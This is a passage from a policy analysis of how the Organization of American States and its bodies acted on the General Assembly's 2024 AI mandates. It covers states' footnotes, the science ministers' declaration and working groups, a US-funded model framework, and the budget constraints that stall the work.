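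Argentina announced footnotes to two passages of the 2024 democracy resolution, both of which mention gender equality. One is a recital in the section where the Assembly condemns hate speech "including in the digital sphere", so the footnote could look like a reservation about online speech. The recital says that states need to address the causes of hate speech, particularly through education, a culture of peace and gender equality. The other passage is a paragraph on training for judicial facilitators, community volunteers who help people gain access to justice.

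The provisional text shows that Argentina intends to write these footnotes but does not include their content. Argentina may be objecting to the gender equality language in both passages, although each also covers other subjects. Argentina did not mark the paragraph on digital hate speech, so there is little reason to read its footnote as a position on regulating online platforms.

Several states added footnotes to the security resolution. The United States and Canada comment on nuclear weapons, and Brazil rejects the wording of the section on climate change and security. None of the footnotes concerns the AI paragraphs, including the request for a study on expanding the use of AI in public security. No state recorded an objection to that request comparable to the American objection about regulation.

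Argentina announced a footnote to the whole security resolution, which formally covers every paragraph on AI. This does not show that Argentina disagreed with any of those paragraphs. Argentina gave no reason in the announcement, and it had joined the US statement on AI at the UN three months earlier.

Reservations to a whole text often have nothing to do with its subject. The OAS volume for 2021 shows that Mexico, Nicaragua, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines attached footnotes about Venezuela's representation to declarations on the Malvinas Islands (also called the Falklands) and on sustainable development. Antigua and Barbuda added that, until further notice, it would not consider itself bound by any declaration or resolution of the session. Counting such footnotes as opposition would make these states appear to oppose everything the Assembly adopted.

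A footnote to a specific passage is far more informative than a general one. In the 2023 declaration on migrant children, Trinidad and Tobago declined to join the consensus on three numbered paragraphs because they were inconsistent with its immigration and education laws. In its footnote on AI, the United States similarly identifies a claim and gives a reason for rejecting it.

### States without a footnote

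Most OAS members wrote no footnote on AI in 2024. Some may have agreed with the text or been indifferent to it, while others may have already won the changes they wanted during the negotiations. For example, the qualifier "at the national level" in the recital on regulation could be a concession to states that did not want international rules, or it could have been in the first draft.

The adopted resolution names no sponsor for the section on AI. Elsewhere in the provisional security text, a bracket left from the negotiations marks a proposal to add the Dominican Republic to a paragraph on support for Caribbean states against arms trafficking. The AI paragraphs contain no such brackets.

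CEBRI's *The Hour of International Law* describes a voluntary group of states that Brazil and Mexico launched to support the Inter-American Juridical Committee and promote international law. The two governments might therefore favor the role the recital gives international law, but their membership in the group is not evidence that either drafted the recital.

### Positions since 2024

The administration that took the US position of June 2024 left office in January 2025. Canada Caribbean Institute's *Haiti* (2025) reported that at the Assembly's June 2025 session in Antigua and Barbuda, Christopher Landau of the US State Department recalled that President Trump had ordered a review of US membership in all international organizations. The review was about whether membership served US interests, not about AI, but it put the value of the OAS itself in question.

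Wider disputes can also leave little attention for AI. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds that growing ideological polarization since the early 2000s has made it harder for OAS members to set a common agenda. Before the 2026 session in Panama, Newsroom Panama listed democracy, Venezuela, Haiti, security and organized crime among the main subjects, but not AI. Governments could still raise AI under security or development.

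UN votes show more clearly how the US position changed. The United States supported a resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at the national, regional and global levels.

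A similar shift followed on civilian AI. In August 2025, the UN adopted the terms of reference for a scientific panel on AI without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). On February 12, 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against (Associated Press, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). Paraguay had hosted the 2024 OAS session and had written no footnote to the AI recital.

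## What OAS bodies did with the AI mandates

The region's science and technology ministers responded directly to the Assembly's AI mandates when they met in Washington on December 12 and 13, 2024. In their declaration, OAS's *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024), they quoted the Assembly's call for a dialogue on AI and development and recalled the two tasks under the AI heading of its security resolution. Other OAS work on AI has different origins. Some began before 2024, and some rests on mandates from ministers or money from a donor.

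### The ministers' declaration and its working groups

The ministers meet every few years within CIDI and had last met in 2021. When the Assembly called for a dialogue in June 2024, the OAS had already started one. In 2023 it hosted two policy discussions on AI, and the Inter-American Committee on Science and Technology (COMCYT) held its tenth meeting. Officials, technology executives and researchers from 26 member states took part in these events, which highlighted an urgent need for regional cooperation on AI guidelines. The Assembly's paragraph gave the ministers a mandate to cite at their December meeting, but they might well have taken up AI without it.

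In a recital, the ministers recognized that there was "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use AI responsibly for development, but they also acknowledged a digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean, a network on digital government and a series of summits on AI ethics. OAS member states had also launched a framework on data governance and AI in 2023, according to OECD's *Inter-American Framework and Guidelines on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA)* (2026). The framework includes guidelines, a regional study and a model policy for countries building their own rules.

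The ministers went further than the dialogue that the Assembly had requested. They committed themselves to define and carry out an inter-American AI agenda, and recommended that states develop model governance frameworks, which each country could adapt to its own circumstances. They also recommended or requested several tasks for SEDI:

- bring together officials, companies and civil society groups to help develop the models
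- arrange training on AI for policymakers
- share expertise with the OAS bodies for democracy, human rights and security
- coordinate with development banks and other regional organizations to avoid duplicating their work

The ministers created two working groups within COMCYT to help carry out the declaration and its plan of action. One covers governance, regulatory and institutional models for AI, and the other covers a framework for regional cooperation. The ministers also elected Peru to chair COMCYT from 2024 to 2027, with Costa Rica and Honduras as vice-chairs (OAS, *VII Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology*, 2024).

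The declaration does not set a deadline for either group or specify what it must produce. The first group could meet its task with either a comparison of national laws or a complete model law. A ministry drafting its first AI law would probably gain more from model clauses with an explanation of the alternatives than from another list of principles. The ministers did not guarantee the groups any money, but encouraged states to fund the work according to the resources available in each country and at the OAS.

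### The model regulatory framework

At the same meeting, the OAS and the United States launched a separate project, "Developing an Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework for the Americas". The U.S. Mission to the OAS (2024) announced more than $1.1 million in grant funding for it. Kim Osborne, the head of SEDI, called a model regulatory framework a centerpiece of the project (OAS, 2024). The project was also meant to reduce risks such as bias and privacy violations.

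The grant shows that the United States was willing at the time to pay for regional work on AI rules, even though six months earlier it had objected in a footnote to the Assembly's claim that AI needs regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a model does not bind any government.

That support soon became uncertain. On January 20, 2025, less than six weeks after the launch, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign assistance. US agencies told the OAS to suspend 49 projects that they funded through voluntary contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026). By January 2026 they had allowed 18 to resume and ended the other 31, which included development and security work and had $13.1 million left to spend. The AI project depended on the same kind of funding, but these totals do not show what happened to it.

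The project also overlapped with the first COMCYT group, which was to deal with regulatory models, and with the 2023 framework on data governance, which already had a model policy. The simplest arrangement would be for the project's staff to draft a text, since the project had the money, and for the working group to negotiate it under its mandate. One reason to keep some distance between them is that governments may be slower to trust a model that one powerful member paid for than one they negotiated in their own committee.

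### Centers of excellence and the youth academy

The network of technology centers has grown since the Assembly encouraged states to enlarge it. The Assembly listed five centers in June 2024. In December the ministers thanked seven. The two additions were a center on biotechnology and health sciences in Panama and one on ocean technologies at the University of São Paulo in Brazil.

The Panamanian center was formally designated only in early 2026, when the OAS and Panama's science agency signed an agreement. This brought the number of confirmed centers to seven, according to Roadblock Radio's *OAS* (2026), so the ministers had counted the Panamanian center before it was confirmed. Neither addition specializes in AI, and the network still has two centers with AI in their remit, in Chile and Colombia, as it did when the Assembly adopted its resolution.

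The Panamanian institute will study trends in biodiversity, the search for useful biological compounds, and health sciences. The institute partly matches the trend-mapping center the Assembly had suggested, but in a narrower field. Panama and the OAS also announced a regional conference on AI and biotechnology for the second half of 2026.

The network was already under way when the Assembly supported it, so the Assembly does not deserve credit for all of this growth. The ministers decided to develop the network in 2021, three years before the Assembly's paragraph. Roadblock Radio links the Panamanian agreement to the priorities of the ministers' 2024 meeting and does not mention an Assembly resolution. The Assembly's support may still have helped.

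The ministers launched the youth academy in 2021 with a goal of 10,000 trainees by 2024, which the Assembly later repeated. When the ministers met again, with less than three weeks of 2024 left, they recalled the goal in their declaration but did not state how many people the academy had trained. They called for more courses and participants, with particular attention to AI skills, but did not set a new number or date.

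Total enrollment would not be enough to judge whether the academy met its goal, because many people who register for free online courses never finish them. The number of certificates would be a better measure, and a survey of graduates' jobs would be better still.

### Legal studies and security tasks

The Assembly had asked the Department of International Law to publicize the Juridical Committee's two studies. The Department could do this through courses and publications, but these would not turn the studies into rules or require governments to act on them.

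The ministers' declaration did not give the jurists a larger role, though it could have. In a recital, the ministers noted that the OAS's legal system had the experience to help states develop model frameworks for AI. But they did not cite the Assembly's 2024 resolution on international law, and no operative paragraph named the Juridical Committee. They assigned the work on model frameworks to COMCYT and recommended only that SEDI cooperate with other relevant OAS bodies.

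It makes sense for science officials to write the first draft, since they are more likely to know how companies build and test AI systems and can revise technical advice quickly. But a model law also has to settle legal questions, such as who compensates a person harmed by a faulty system and how that person can obtain the evidence. The Juridical Committee had already studied legal responsibility and children's rights, and a framework written without the committee's help could miss that work.

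On security, the ministers recalled the CHS session on AI, planned for 2025, and the public security study, and called for "synergies" with them. They did not mention the joint session on cyberspace. They cited the security resolution by its draft number, AG/doc.5845/24 rev.1, so searching the declaration for "3031" will not find the citation.

The recommendation that SEDI work with other secretariats matters most for the public security study, because the Assembly did not mention human rights when it requested that study. The ministers wanted AI policies to consider human rights law and security concerns together, where appropriate. If the security secretariat followed that approach, it would have to examine whether policing tools are fair and lawful as well as effective.

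The ministers' meeting did not fulfill any of the security tasks, even though its organizers invited leaders from all four fields of OAS work. It was a discussion among science ministers, not a session of the CHS, whose members are diplomats responsible for security. The committee's yearly list of outstanding mandates is the most direct way to check which of its tasks remain open.

In March 2025, members of parliament from 18 countries visited Washington with ParlAmericas, an organization of the region's national legislatures. The program in ParlAmericas' *Seguridad multidimensional y cooperación regional* (2025) includes a session on security threats, among them the role of AI. This session, held at OAS headquarters, is easy to confuse with the CHS session, which was set for the same year and on a closely related subject. But the participants were legislators and invited specialists, so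 it could not take the place of a committee meeting of member states.

### Work with other origins

During the same visit, ParlAmericas and SEDI signed a memorandum on cooperation in new technologies, including AI. They agreed to help the region build skills in data governance, anticipating technological change and making policy from evidence. This is close to what the Assembly wanted in its development resolution, but the report on the visit credits the delegation with advancing two other Assembly resolutions, from 2022 and 2023, on the participation of legislatures in the OAS.

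Labor ministries have dealt with AI under another mandate, the Declaration and Plan of Action of Bogotá. RIAL, the OAS network of labor ministries, cites it as the basis for a workshop that Colombia's labor ministry organized with the OAS. The workshop was meant to help labor ministries respond to the effects of technology, particularly AI, on work. RIAL reports that delegations from 29 countries attended, along with the AI centers in Chile and Colombia and representatives of workers and employers.

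The table separates the authority for each activity from its resemblance to the Assembly's AI paragraphs.

| Activity | Stated basis or origin | Connection to the 2024 AI mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and AI framework, 2023 | Launched by member states | Came before them |
| Science ministers' declaration, December 2024 | Assembly resolutions on development and security | Cites them directly |
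| COMCYT working groups, December 2024 | Ministers' declaration | Indirect, through the declaration |
| AI policy framework project, December 2024 | Partnership with the United States | Launched at the ministers' meeting |
| ParlAmericas memorandum, March 2025 | Cooperation between ParlAmericas and SEDI | Similar subject |
| Labor workshop | Bogotá declaration and plan of action | Similar subject |
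| Panamanian center, early 2026 | Agreement with Panama, linked to the ministers' priorities | Indirect, and not mainly about AI |

An activity can help meet a mandate without citing it. A labor workshop on AI, for example, is still a dialogue on AI. But a matching subject and a later date are not enough to show that the Assembly caused an activity, especially at a time when almost every international organization was starting work on AI.

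The General Secretariat launched an AI Task Force in June 2026, but that does not mean that the Assembly asked for this particular unit, because the Secretary General can set up offices and hire staff to implement OAS mandates. A task force that modernizes the secretariat's own work could make the organization more efficient, but the Assembly's 2024 paragraphs on AI mostly concern help for member states.

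### Why mandates stall

The Congressional Research Service found that member states have repeatedly given the OAS new responsibilities without a matching increase in funds. Spending from the Regular Fund, which comes from members' dues and pays for daily operations, was $88.7 million in 2024 and $88.6 million in 2025, the year after the Assembly adopted its AI tasks. The OAS's Audit Committee has warned that for more than a decade the annual budgets have fallen well short of what programs and administration require.

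Voluntary contributions paid for another $69.4 million of spending in 2025, about 42 percent of the total. Donors give this money for specific projects, so a mandate is more likely to advance if a donor cares about it. For example, the model framework supported by the US grant had more than $1.1 million in funding, although the Assembly had not asked for it. The resolutions provided no money for the tasks that the Assembly did request.

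The OAS cannot be sure of receiving all the dues it is owed. The United States is responsible for almost half of the Regular Fund, but it paid only $29.2 million of the $46.3 million it owed for its 2025 fiscal year. By March 2026 it had paid a similar share for the following year, and the administration requested no money for the OAS for 2027. A member that pays late or not at all keeps its vote, so it can support a new mandate while withholding part of the money for the staff who would carry it out.

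The cuts have also reduced staffing. More than 50 staff members left the OAS because of the terminated US projects, and the General Secretariat now has about 960 employees, compared with the roughly 1,100 that the Congressional Research Service reported in May 2025. An OAS fund provides seed money for development projects, but its allocations for 2024 to 2027 are for climate-related activities.

A lack of money is more likely to delay a study of policing tools in more than 30 countries, which needs specialists and months of work, than a committee session, which needs only a room, interpreters, a few speakers and a date that the delegations accept. If an OAS body fails to hold a session, low political priority or disagreement over the agenda is at least as likely a cause as the budget.

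Because of the shortage, some analysts want the OAS to transfer its development programs to institutions such as the Inter-American Development Bank, which has more money for digital projects and the experts to run them. But officials from several member states, particularly in the Caribbean, have argued that the OAS already gives development too little attention compared with democracy and human rights. For AI, the bank could finance systems and training while the OAS negotiated common models among governments.

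The Assembly usually renews mandates when work is unfinished. It did so in 2023 for development tasks left over from the Lima session, which was reasonable after such a short interval. Renewal also keeps a useful task from disappearing after one bad year. But the original shortage of staff and money remains unless the Assembly also changes the budget, drops other tasks or finds a donor.
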